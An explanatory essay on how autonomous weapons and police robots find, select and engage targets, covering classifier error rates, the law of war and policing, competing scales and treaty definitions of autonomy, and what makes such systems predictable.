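# Predictability and Human Understanding of Autonomous Weapons and Police Robots

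## Robots that can use force, and the rules they come under

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Simple ones have existed for decades. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters on its own. "Police robot" is a looser term. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, includes any machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result, which covers wheeled bomb-disposal machines, four-legged "dogs" and aerial drones. Police have rarely used these robots for force, and a person still controls many of them. Two events about three weeks apart in mid-2026 illustrate the range.

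On July 6 a small Russian drone, about the shape of a model aeroplane, flew toward a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had programmed it to go to that station, but once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely a propane tank. Before reaching the target, the drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

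The evidence that this drone is autonomous comes from wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports no antennas, no radio signals from any of the half-dozen drones flying together, a cheap Nvidia minicomputer on board, and unencrypted code that experts could read. A missing antenna rules out only a pilot controlling the drone by radio, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The code is better evidence because it reportedly showed which kinds of object the system could recognise and attack. But that account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the wrecks that reporters saw came from other drones.

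The police case is from Sacramento County, California, where deputies had tracked a wanted man to the dark corner of a garage. He was gripping a large knife and did not respond to anyone. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) describes how the deputies taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to a drone and one of them flew it to within inches of the man, until the magnet snapped onto the knife and pulled it out of his hand. A person steered the drone for the whole flight. Taking away a knife is a relatively mild use of force, and police have used robots for much more severe force. In Lubbock, Texas, the officer controlling a bomb squad robot released tear gas into a hotel room and then drove the robot over the suspect, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with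 explosives they had attached to a robot.

### The steps of a use of force

A use of force goes through roughly the same steps whether people or machines carry it out. The steps are finding an object or a person, identifying it, selecting it from among other candidates, deciding that force against it is justified, engaging it, and assessing the result.

Three components matter when a machine does some of this. A sensor, such as a camera or a radar receiver, turns the surroundings into data. A target profile is a description, fixed in advance, of what the weapon should treat as a target, and it must consist of things a sensor can detect. The profile can be very simple. For example, the American Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, which the German research institute GIGA (2026) lists among existing systems, detects the heat signatures of vehicles. A learned classifier is a program that sorts sensor data into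 categories using patterns it has learned from examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Developers train it on thousands of images of, for example, rivers, military trucks or people.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the weapon's software analyses sensor data and compares it with a target profile, and a match triggers the force. Because the surroundings set off the weapon, the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

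A Swedish test in January 2026 went through nearly the whole sequence without a pilot stepping in. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) gives the details. People set the limits of the mission, which included a map they had drawn, as Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported. Someone pressed a button to start. The drone then flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable of them, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. (The manufacturer's own press release about the event did not mention the strike, so the public account rests mostly on the company that supplied the software.)

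The drone relies mainly on its sensor to find objects. The camera delivers a stream of images, and the classifier picks out the patches that look like objects of some kind. The profile limits what counts as worth picking out, and the map limits where the drone may look.

The classifier identifies an object by giving it a label and, usually, a score for how well the label fits. It can only use the categories its developers gave it. If a drone's classifier has categories for "truck" and "tank", it cannot represent "truck that a family is using to leave town", although a person looking at the same picture might recognize this from the mattresses on the roof.

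Selecting means choosing among the things identified. In the Swedish test the software ranked the objects by value, so somebody must have decided beforehand, directly or through the training, what makes one vehicle worth more than another. The Zaporizhzhia drone also departed from common practice at this step. Kramer writes that earlier Russian and Ukrainian models use AI only for the "last mile", after a remote pilot has picked the target, when the software locks on and follows it in. The newer kind also picks the target. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* describes Russia's position in late 2026 similarly, with automatic lock-on already in use and Ukrainian intelligence reporting drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets.

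None of the three components decides whether force is justified. That depends on who is nearby, what the object is being used for that day and what destroying it would achieve. A match shows only that an image fits a profile, and a profile of propane tanks contains no information about any of these things. In practice, the machine goes straight from selecting a target to engaging it, and any decision about whether force was justified was made earlier by the person who launched it. In Sweden, a pilot was standing by with a working link and could have taken over, but if the Ukrainian findings are right, nobody could have done so in Zaporizhzhia.

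While a weapon is engaging a target, its sensor has to keep the object in view, and its software has to find the object again in each new image and steer toward it. The Zaporizhzhia drone failed at this stage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone could not get round a building beside the station. Three people died, although the software that recognised propane tanks may have worked.

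Assessing requires another look, which a drone that blows itself up cannot take. Without an antenna, this one could not have sent back its last images either. Assessing was much easier for the deputies in Sacramento. Once the knife was gone, they could establish that the man was in an altered state of consciousness and had not been lying in wait for them.

### When the classifier is wrong

A false positive is a match where there is no target, as when a classifier labels a bakery van "military truck". In a weapon, this error directs force at people and things that should not be attacked.

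A false negative occurs when the classifier misses a real target, for example by labeling a military truck under a camouflage net as "bushes". The weapon then flies on and either fails in its task or keeps searching until something else matches.

If developers require a higher score before the software declares a match, false positives fall and false negatives rise. They usually cannot eliminate both, and how much the remaining errors matter depends heavily on where the system is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On a road near the front with 500 of each, it flags 450 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so about 98% of its matches are right. Over a city with 10 military trucks and 990 civilian ones, the same classifier flags 9 military trucks and about 20 civilian ones, so more than two-thirds of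 its matches are wrong. An accuracy figure alone is therefore of rather little use to a commander in predicting what will happen in a given street.

A score threshold is a single number that someone fixes before the flight. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue against treating the certainty an attacker needs as one particular threshold, partly because armed forces do not choose targets that way. If they are right, no single threshold is legally correct for every attack.

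An attack can be wrong even when the classifier identifies the target correctly. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment centres. A drone that recognises a propane tank and hits it has made no technical error. If the tank was a civilian object, the fault lies with the people who put propane tanks in the target profile.

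### The rules in war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, protects civilians and limits how war is fought. Three of its rules on attacks matter most for autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues set them out with their treaty sources, mainly the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the rule that attackers must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. That advantage can disappear quickly. A house full of enemy soldiers is a lawful target, but it generally stops being one once they have left for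 good, even if it looks the same from the air.

Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attacker with no idea what a weapon will do cannot compare them properly. There is also no common unit for a bystander's life and a destroyed radar. Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts accept statistical tools as an aid to this judgement but deny that a calculation can replace it.

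Precautions in attack are the practical duties that go with the other two rules. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. These duties fall on people. An attacker who launches a drone with no radio link cannot call off the attack afterwards, and so must take more care before launch.

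Kramer reports that some experts draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rules. They argue that weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit, whereas a drone with a classifier can at least check before it strikes. This is a fair criticism of shells, but a gun crew knows roughly where its shell will land, while the people who launch a self-targeting drone may know only the area in which it will select a target.

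### The rule for police

Outside armed conflict, the main international texts on the use of force are two United Nations instruments, the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials of 1979 and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms of 1990. They are not treaties, but Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* points out that many of their central norms are widely regarded as binding law.

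Police may use force only when it is necessary for a lawful purpose and proportionate to the threat. The Basic Principles set stricter rules for firearms. Officers may use them against a person only in a few situations, mostly involving an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are not enough. Intentional killing is lawful only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Before firing, officers must normally identify themselves and give a clear warning.

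"Proportionate" has different meanings in the law of war and the law of policing, and the two are easy to confuse. In war, the attacker weighs harm to civilians against military advantage and does not count the lives of the enemy soldiers under attack. A police officer has to weigh the harm to the suspect.

The rules for soldiers and police differ in what makes a person a lawful target. A soldier may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, even when they are asleep, eating or walking away, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A police officer may not shoot someone for belonging to a category. The officer must respond to what that person is doing at the time, and stop using force when the person stops doing it.

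The second task, judging conduct, is much harder for a machine. Some military targets, such as radar transmitters, have a stable signature that a profile can capture. Conduct changes from one second to the next, and its meaning often depends on what the person intends. A profile for the Sacramento garage might have been "person, holding knife, not complying", and the man would have matched it exactly while being no danger to anyone who kept their distance. Some IHL rules also depend on conduct, since a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes a lawful target and a soldier who raises his hands stops being one. In war, too, target profiles help least in such cases.

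### Who has to predict, and who has to understand

People differ a good deal in how well they can predict what a machine that can use force will do and understand why it does it. States have argued about the military side of this issue in Geneva since 2014.

The people who build and approve the machine, including engineers, testers and the lawyers who review new weapons, have to predict how it will behave in places where they have never tried it. GIGA argues that programmers cannot foresee how algorithms that keep learning in deployment will evolve. The Zaporizhzhia drone was probably simpler. A Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Kramer called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Its makers presumably knew what it was supposed to recognise, but they still sent it into a city where it could not get past a building.

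The machine's users are the commanders who send it and the people who steer it, approve its actions or watch over it. GIGA complains that these users do not understand how the system reaches its decisions. That would apply to whoever launched the Zaporizhzhia drone, who knew which gas station it was heading for but probably not which tank it would select. It does not apply to the deputy with the magnet, who controlled his drone himself and so knew what it would do next, though he could not predict what the man would do.

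The people who face the machine, whether civilians, enemy soldiers, suspects or passers-by, have had no training on it and have seconds to work out what it is targeting. The student in Zaporizhzhia saw the drone coming and ran, with no way of knowing what its target was. A suspect can drop a knife in front of an officer and expect the officer to notice, but when he faces a robot he has to guess whether anyone is watching.

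## Levels of autonomy

How much people have to predict about a robot depends partly on how many tasks it carries out without them. Since the 1970s, engineers have tried to express this as a level of autonomy, usually a number. The several scales now in use measure different things, so a weapon can rank at the top of one and in the middle of another.

### The scales

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 MIT report on remotely operated submersibles. At level 1 a person makes every decision alone. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person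 hears about it afterwards. At level 10 the person has no part in it.

This scale ranks systems by who makes the decision, regardless of how difficult the decision is. A landmine explodes without anyone approving it or being informed, so it would score about 10, even though it only reacts to weight.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, kept the ten levels but applied them separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A ship's radar might do nearly all of the acquiring and analysing while the captain still decides what to do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose a level for each stage, and to be more careful about automating decisions when mistakes could have serious consequences.

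Military debates mostly use three categories. A person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for approval before each attack, *on the loop* if the machine attacks by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene. These categories are vague. "On the loop" covers both a supervisor who has ten minutes to stop an attack and one who has five seconds, which may be too short to intervene effectively.

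Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, proposed five levels specifically for weapons. At level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the person has only a limited time to veto the program's choice. At level 5, the program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement. The scale covers only the choice of a target and leaves out the machine's other tasks, such as flying and searching.

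One scale for police robots has four levels, and its terms also appear in a longer scale for robots in general by Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014). A person controls every movement of a *teleoperated* robot. A person also steers an *assisted* robot, but it sometimes intervenes, for example by braking before it hits a wall. Under *shared or supervisory control*, the robot does much of the task while a person watches, corrects it and can take over. Under *executive control*, a person only gives the robot a goal, such as "search the second floor", and the robot plans and carries out the rest. Most small drones steady themselves in the air, so even the Sacramento deputy who steered his drone all the way to the knife was probably flying an assisted one. The scale mostly describes driving and flying, and a robot's level on it does not show who controls any weapon on board.

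### Five machines

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun on a ship's deck with its own radars. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), it has been in service since 1980 and searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks for a kill, all without operator input during the engagement. It judges threats by simple physical measures, such as an object's speed and whether it is heading for the ship. While the gun fires, the radar tracks both the incoming missile and the bullets, and the computer shifts the barrels to close the gap between them. The crew can also set the gun to wait for permission before firing.

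A crew can launch a Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) explains that the weapon circles, listens for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems. If it finds a match, it dives at the transmitter, but it breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

The pilot of a small drone with terminal guidance flies it by radio, watching the picture from its camera, and marks a target on the screen. Software on the drone then searches each new image for the marked patch and steers to keep that patch in the centre. The drone no longer needs the radio link, which is useful because jamming is often worst close to the target.

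A bomb-disposal robot is basically a remote-controlled vehicle with cameras and an arm. The operator drives it with a joystick and gives separate commands to close the gripper or fire the disruptor, which typically shoots water into a bomb to break it up before it can explode.

Patrol robots navigate autonomously, but people decide how to respond to what the robots detect. Knightscope's K5, for example, is an unarmed robot that drives itself along a route mapped by staff, uses laser scanners and cameras to avoid people and benches, and returns to its charger on its own. If it detects a person in a closed area, it sends an alert, and a human operator decides what to do.

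The table gives the usual division of work, following the steps of a use of force with movement added.

| Function | Phalanx, automatic mode | Harpy-type munition | Drone with terminal guidance | Bomb robot | Patrol robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Crew steers the ship; machine aims the gun | Machine, in an area people chose | Pilot, then machine for the last stretch | Operator | Machine, on a mapped route |
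| Finding | Machine | Machine | Pilot | Operator | Machine |
| Identifying | Machine, by speed and course | Machine, by radar signal | Pilot | Operator | Machine flags, person checks |
| Selecting a target | Machine | Machine | Pilot | Operator | None |
| Deciding that force is justified | Crew, when switching to automatic | People, before launch | Pilot, before lock-on | Operator or commander, at the time | None |
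| Engaging | Machine | Machine | Machine, after lock-on | Operator | None |
| Assessing the result | Machine | People, by other means | People, often with a second drone | Operator, by camera | None |

### Does a machine have one level?

Most of these machines have no single level of autonomy, because the level varies by function. Only the bomb robot's column comes close to showing the same answer from top to bottom. The patrol robot finds its own way through a crowd but cannot use force at all. The Phalanx is bolted to a deck and never has to navigate, but it can destroy an aircraft with no further command. The patrol robot therefore ranks higher on movement and the Phalanx on force. Averaging the levels would be even worse, because it would give the drone with terminal guidance a middling score and hide the fact that the only thing it does alone is hit the target.

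A police department could mount a weapon on a patrol robot and have an officer fire it from a remote console. The robot would drive under executive control, but its weapon would be teleoperated. A spokesman could truthfully call the robot either "autonomous" or "remote-controlled", and the public would draw quite different conclusions from each term.

The level can also change during a mission. A drone with terminal guidance may be under a pilot's control for twenty minutes and guide itself for the last few seconds. A sailor can change the Phalanx's level by changing a setting. Sometimes the level changes without anyone choosing it. The Swedish drone tested in January 2026 had a person on the loop because a pilot was standing by with a working radio link. If jamming had cut the link halfway, the person would have been out of the loop. The level therefore depends partly on the circumstances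 of a flight and not only on the drone's design, so a manufacturer cannot fully specify it in advance.

Two weapons on the same level may also have little in common. The Lieber Institute piece compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. In one mode, the bomb learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and looks for them in its camera images. When either weapon picks its own target, it is at Sharkey's level 5. But the Harpy looks for a radar signal, and an enemy air-defence radar that is transmitting is a military objective almost by definition. The bomb relies on appearance, which is only a proxy for the legally relevant features. Sari concludes that the machine does a larger share of the work in the bomb than in the Harpy. A scale that ends at "no human involvement" cannot record that difference, and a high score does not by itself mean that a weapon is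 hard to predict.

### Describing the tasks instead

Some researchers would give up levels of autonomy. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) cites a 2013 article in which Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues dismissed discrete levels as meaningless and possibly dangerous. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended dropping levels in 2012. Critics often complain that levels direct attention to the machine, when designers and commanders mainly need to know what work is left for people and whether they can do it.

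For weapons, Sari turns this into a list of which tasks people perform and which the weapon performs. For the Harpy, people have decided that hostile radars are military objectives, assembled the library of signals, set how close a match must be and chosen the area. The weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and selects a particular transmitter. From this list, a commander can learn that human knowledge of the target ends before launch and covers only its category, which the label "Level 5" does not show.

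In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States made a related proposal to other governments. It sorted autonomous functions by how people use them: to strike a specific intended target or group more accurately, to inform a human decision, or to select and engage targets that the operator did not specifically intend to strike when activating the weapon. The same weapon could fall into different categories depending on its use, which is an advantage over levels. However, the scheme relies on the operator's intent, which outsiders will rarely be able to check.

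I would expect most engineers to prefer the list.

Lawyers and procurement officials need rules that apply to some weapons and not to others, but a list of tasks has no obvious cutoff.

### Definitions that decide which rules apply

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Phalanx and the Harpy are autonomous under these definitions, and the drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous.

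Under the directive, an autonomous weapon generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx. A programme manager therefore needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a weapon requires approval. But the directive also requires something close to a task list. According to the annotated text from the think tank CNAS (2023), the controls must show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform.

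Governments may define categories of autonomy to suit their own interests. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. According to Sari, Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets using parameters that people specify but does not select them by its own reasoning. By that standard, hardly any existing machine would count as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that the ministry chose the strict wording so it could reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. Britain has since softened the definition.

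The Geneva negotiators worked on closing this gap as a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Their draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons and linked technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still counts if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Without this provision, a government could say that its weapon is not autonomous because a person told it to look for tanks. The same argument would exempt every such weapon, since a person has told each one what to look for.

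The Group's June 2026 draft added an exception for systems when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This excludes a missile fired at one known radar. Several states thought the exception was too broad. In the August 31 debate, Ireland called it a loophole because an operator's judgement about a group of targets becomes more outdated the longer and farther the weapon flies (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Bangladesh wanted the wording changed to "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose every target in the group.

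The Group adopted its report on September 4. The final definition covers a system that is "capable of" carrying out all three steps, from identification to engagement, without an operator intervening and with deadly results. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair put two explanations on record before the adoption. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The second was that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have determined, such as a particular formation, so giving a system a category within which it picks its own targets does not exclude it from the definition.

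The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to place on either side of this line. According to the Ukrainian account, its operators chose the gas station and its software chose the object to hit. If the operators meant "the tanks at this station", a lawyer could argue that they had determined a specific group, so the exception applies. If they gave the drone a place to search and the category "propane tanks", it was an autonomous weapon. The hardware, code and flight would be the same in both cases. The chair's explanation seems to favour the second reading, but a state accused of using such a drone would surely argue for the first.

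Other parts of the definition are unclear too. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Group replaced "functionally integrated" components with a "combination" of components "operating together". Read literally, the new wording could make a distant sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send the weapon data. The definition probably doesn't cover programs that only suggest targets to people. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that an earlier draft did not cover them, although Sharkey's scale gives them their own level.

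In a working paper submitted before the final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defended the draft definition as workable and as the foundation for every provision that follows. Providing that foundation is the best reason to have a category at all, since negotiators cannot prohibit or restrict "some division of tasks". The wording may still change. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the treaty's members agreed in November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement.

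### A definition in modules

Lundgren and Wood (November 2026) try to keep both the category and the detail. Their base definition is a machine-based weapon system that, if properly functioning, can identify, select and engage targets once activated, without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes attack dogs and human soldiers, who also select and engage targets. "If properly functioning" keeps a weapon in the category, and subject to the rules, when it breaks down.

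Users then add the terms they need to the base definition. The paper offers ten, including the level of autonomy, the functions the machine performs alone, whether it targets people or objects, whether it works in a swarm and whether its designers meant it to kill. A refined definition might describe the Harpy as an anti-materiel weapon system that can search for, match and attack radar transmitters without human input at the time. A treaty could use the base definition for general duties and a narrower one for a ban, such as a ban on weapons that target people.

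Lundgren and Wood contrast this with stricter definitions, such as Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard's from 2022, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. They object that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition rules out lawful autonomous weapons from the start. This objection seems overstated. Taddeo and Blanchard treat an agent's ability to rewrite its own rules as optional, and ordinary tracking software changes its internal state every time it updates its estimate of where a missile is.

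One slot in the modular scheme, "with autonomy of level n", brings back the old problem of defining levels, because the paper leaves that to the user. Users can avoid the problem by leaving the slot empty and filling in the functions instead, which seems the better choice. Governments could also still argue over which modules belong in a treaty, much as they argued over "specific" in Geneva.

### Measuring autonomy from outside

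All these definitions assume that someone knows what the machine can do, but an air-defence crew watching an unfamiliar drone does not. Pittman proposes estimating the drone's level of autonomy from its behaviour alone. The observer first needs a table of how people perform each action, such as the speed, duration and angle of a turn. Software then writes the drone's actions as a sequence and compares it with the human sequence by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If a human pilot would fly "left, climb" and the drone flies "left, left, climb", the distance is 1. The method treats a larger distance as a sign of greater autonomy and rates the drone on a five-level scale.

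Pittman presents this as a theoretical framework and has not tested it on any machine. It only covers actions with a recorded human equivalent, and Pittman accepts that an adversary could feed it misleading behaviour. The bigger problem is the assumption that autonomous machines move less like people than human-controlled machines do. A drone trained on recordings of skilled pilots would get a low autonomy score even when flying entirely on its own, while one flown by a nervous beginner might get a high score.

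A drone's flight path does not reveal whether a person or software chose its target. A drone whose pilot marked a propane tank could fly the same path into it as a drone whose software selected the tank. Ukrainian experts had to examine wreckage and read the code to determine which kind of drone had come down in Zaporizhzhia.

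## Three meanings of predictability

People who argue about whether autonomous weapons are predictable often mean different things by "predictable". An expert who had read the code of the Zaporizhzhia drone could have said what kinds of object it was built to attack, but not which tank it would pick that day, or that it would hit a wall and kill three people. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates three meanings of the word.

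*Technical predictability* is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing. If a classifier recognised 95 of every 100 tanks on the test range and recognises about 95 of every 100 at the front, its technical predictability is high. It would be just as high if the classifier recognised only 40 of every 100 in both places. Technical predictability is hard to establish when a system can pass a test and later fail the same test. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, warns that generative AI can be non-deterministic, which means that the same input may produce different outputs.

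*Operational predictability* is how far people can anticipate a system's individual actions on a mission. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may fly as well as it did in testing, but the people who sent it cannot know where it will turn because they do not know the tunnels' layout. He argues that every autonomous system is operationally unpredictable to some degree, even when nothing goes wrong.

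*Outcome predictability* is how well people can anticipate the effects of using the system, including harm to bystanders. It depends partly on the other two kinds of predictability and partly on things engineers can't control, such as who is standing next to the target.

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), draws a similar distinction. Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing the process by which a system carries out a task, and in the broad sense it means knowing what will result. The broad sense doesn't separate what the machine does from the consequences. Separating them is useful for cases like the tunnel drone, whose route can't be predicted but whose outcome is a map and no injuries.

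Each kind of predictability comes in degrees. The ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that "nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable," and suggested that one could in theory express the degrees as probabilities. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) point out in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability depends on the surroundings and on how well the user understands the system, so an engineer cannot measure it once and treat it as fixed.

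### Reliable but unpredictable

Reliability is how seldom a system fails. It differs from predictability because failures can be frequent and still easy to foresee, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes. A drone that loses its radio link every time it flies behind a hill is unreliable, but the failure is predictable, so its pilot can plan for it. The two are easy to confuse because a machine that never failed would be predictable in at least that respect.

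The opposite combination is more dangerous, and it can occur with each kind of predictability. An example for technical predictability is a car's image-recognition system that might read stop signs correctly for years. ICRC describes research in which a few small stickers on a stop sign made such systems mistake it for a speed limit sign. The system's failure rate in ordinary traffic could be tiny, and nobody could have learned from it that stickers would cause this error.

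An incident in the 1991 Gulf War illustrates operational predictability. The American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The gun's reliability record would not have helped anyone foresee this, because the problem arose when two ships' defences acted at the same time.

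The ICRC uses the landmine to illustrate unpredictable outcomes. A mine may explode every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it highly reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, but the person who lays it doesn't know whether a soldier or a child will step on it, or in which year.

Holland Michel put the worry about failures more strongly in a 2021 UNIDIR release, calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". One could reply that insurers know roughly how many houses will burn down next year even though they cannot say which ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows for this by defining predictability so that it can concern either one use of one system or the behaviour of a much larger whole.

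The insurer's method works only if failures are more or less independent, and with weapons they may not be. Corvinak's *Lethal autonomy machine learning operation and predictability* (2025) stresses that mass-produced weapons have practically identical hardware and software, and so share their errors. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, the army can expect about 10 wrong attacks a day, and nearly always between 4 and 16. Suppose instead that all the drones have the same flaw, which a particular kind of weather triggers on one day in a hundred. Each drone is still 99% reliable overall, but all 1,000 attack the wrong thing on the same day.

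### One classifier, three crowds

Outcomes can also change when a classifier's error rates stay the same, as with the military trucks near the front and over the city. In an invented example, a weapon that targets people has a classifier that correctly flags 95% of lawful targets and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The table shows the results for three groups of people.

| Lawful targets present | Civilians present | Targets flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians among those flagged |
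|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 950 | 2 | about 0.2% |
| 200 | 9,500 | 190 | 190 | 50% |
| 50 | 9,950 | about 48 | 199 | about 81% |

The first group could be a military camp with some civilian staff, and the last a town with a few fighters. With T targets and C civilians, the share of civilians among the people flagged is 0.02C / (0.95T + 0.02C). It reaches one half at 47.5 civilians per target (0.95 / 0.02), a ratio most towns would far exceed.

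A better classifier would lower the civilian share in the town, but reducing that share to 1% would require cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.005%, or one person in 20,000.

The town is a terrible place to use this weapon, but the outcome there is fairly predictable. If the errors are independent, a commander who knew the numbers in the last row could forecast between about 170 and 230 wrongly flagged civilians, and should obviously not launch. A commander who does not know which row applies cannot predict the outcome. That could happen because the weapon will travel from the camp to the town, or because a market opens between the briefing and the attack. In either case, a manufacturer can honestly report "95% and 2%", but the commander cannot work out from those figures who is there.

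### Limits that restore some predictability

Several features of a mission make it harder to know which row of the table applies. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues list long range and long duration among the things that make an autonomous weapon more hazardous. Their remedies include geofences (software boundaries that a weapon may not cross) and limits on operating time.

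A limit on a drone's flying time also limits the area it can reach. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and may go in any direction can be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its launch point after five minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After half an hour, the radius is 30 kilometres and the area is over 2,800 square kilometres, 36 times as large, and somebody would have to know who is in all of it. A time limit therefore adds more predictability than one might expect. A geofence limits the area directly, though jamming could defeat it if the drone relies on satellite navigation.

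Civilians move around during the mission. In five minutes, a person can walk about 400 metres and a family can drive across a small town. A commander who has just watched a street for an hour knows fairly well who is there, but that knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches. Checking the street shortly before launch and allowing only a short search reduces this problem. Launching when the street is usually empty also helps, unless the war has changed when people use it.

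The number of attacks matters because small risks add up. In the camp from the table, each flagged person has about a 0.2% chance of being a civilian. A weapon that attacks ten of them has about a 2% chance of hitting at least one civilian, and after a hundred attacks the chance is about one in five. A cap on the number of attacks limits this risk, and also limits how long a fault can continue before a person looks at the results. A drone that explodes when it attacks can attack only once, but the risk still adds up if an army launches five hundred of them.

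Clutter is anything in the surroundings that a sensor can mistake for a target or that hides one. It can change the error rates themselves. The 2% in the example came from a particular group of civilians. If the classifier tends to flag people who carry long tools, the rate may be acceptable in an office district and far too high in a farming village at harvest time. The usual remedies are to keep the weapon in simple surroundings and to give it a narrower target profile. The ICRC observes that the air and the deep sea are generally less complicated than land, which is one reason it is much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car.

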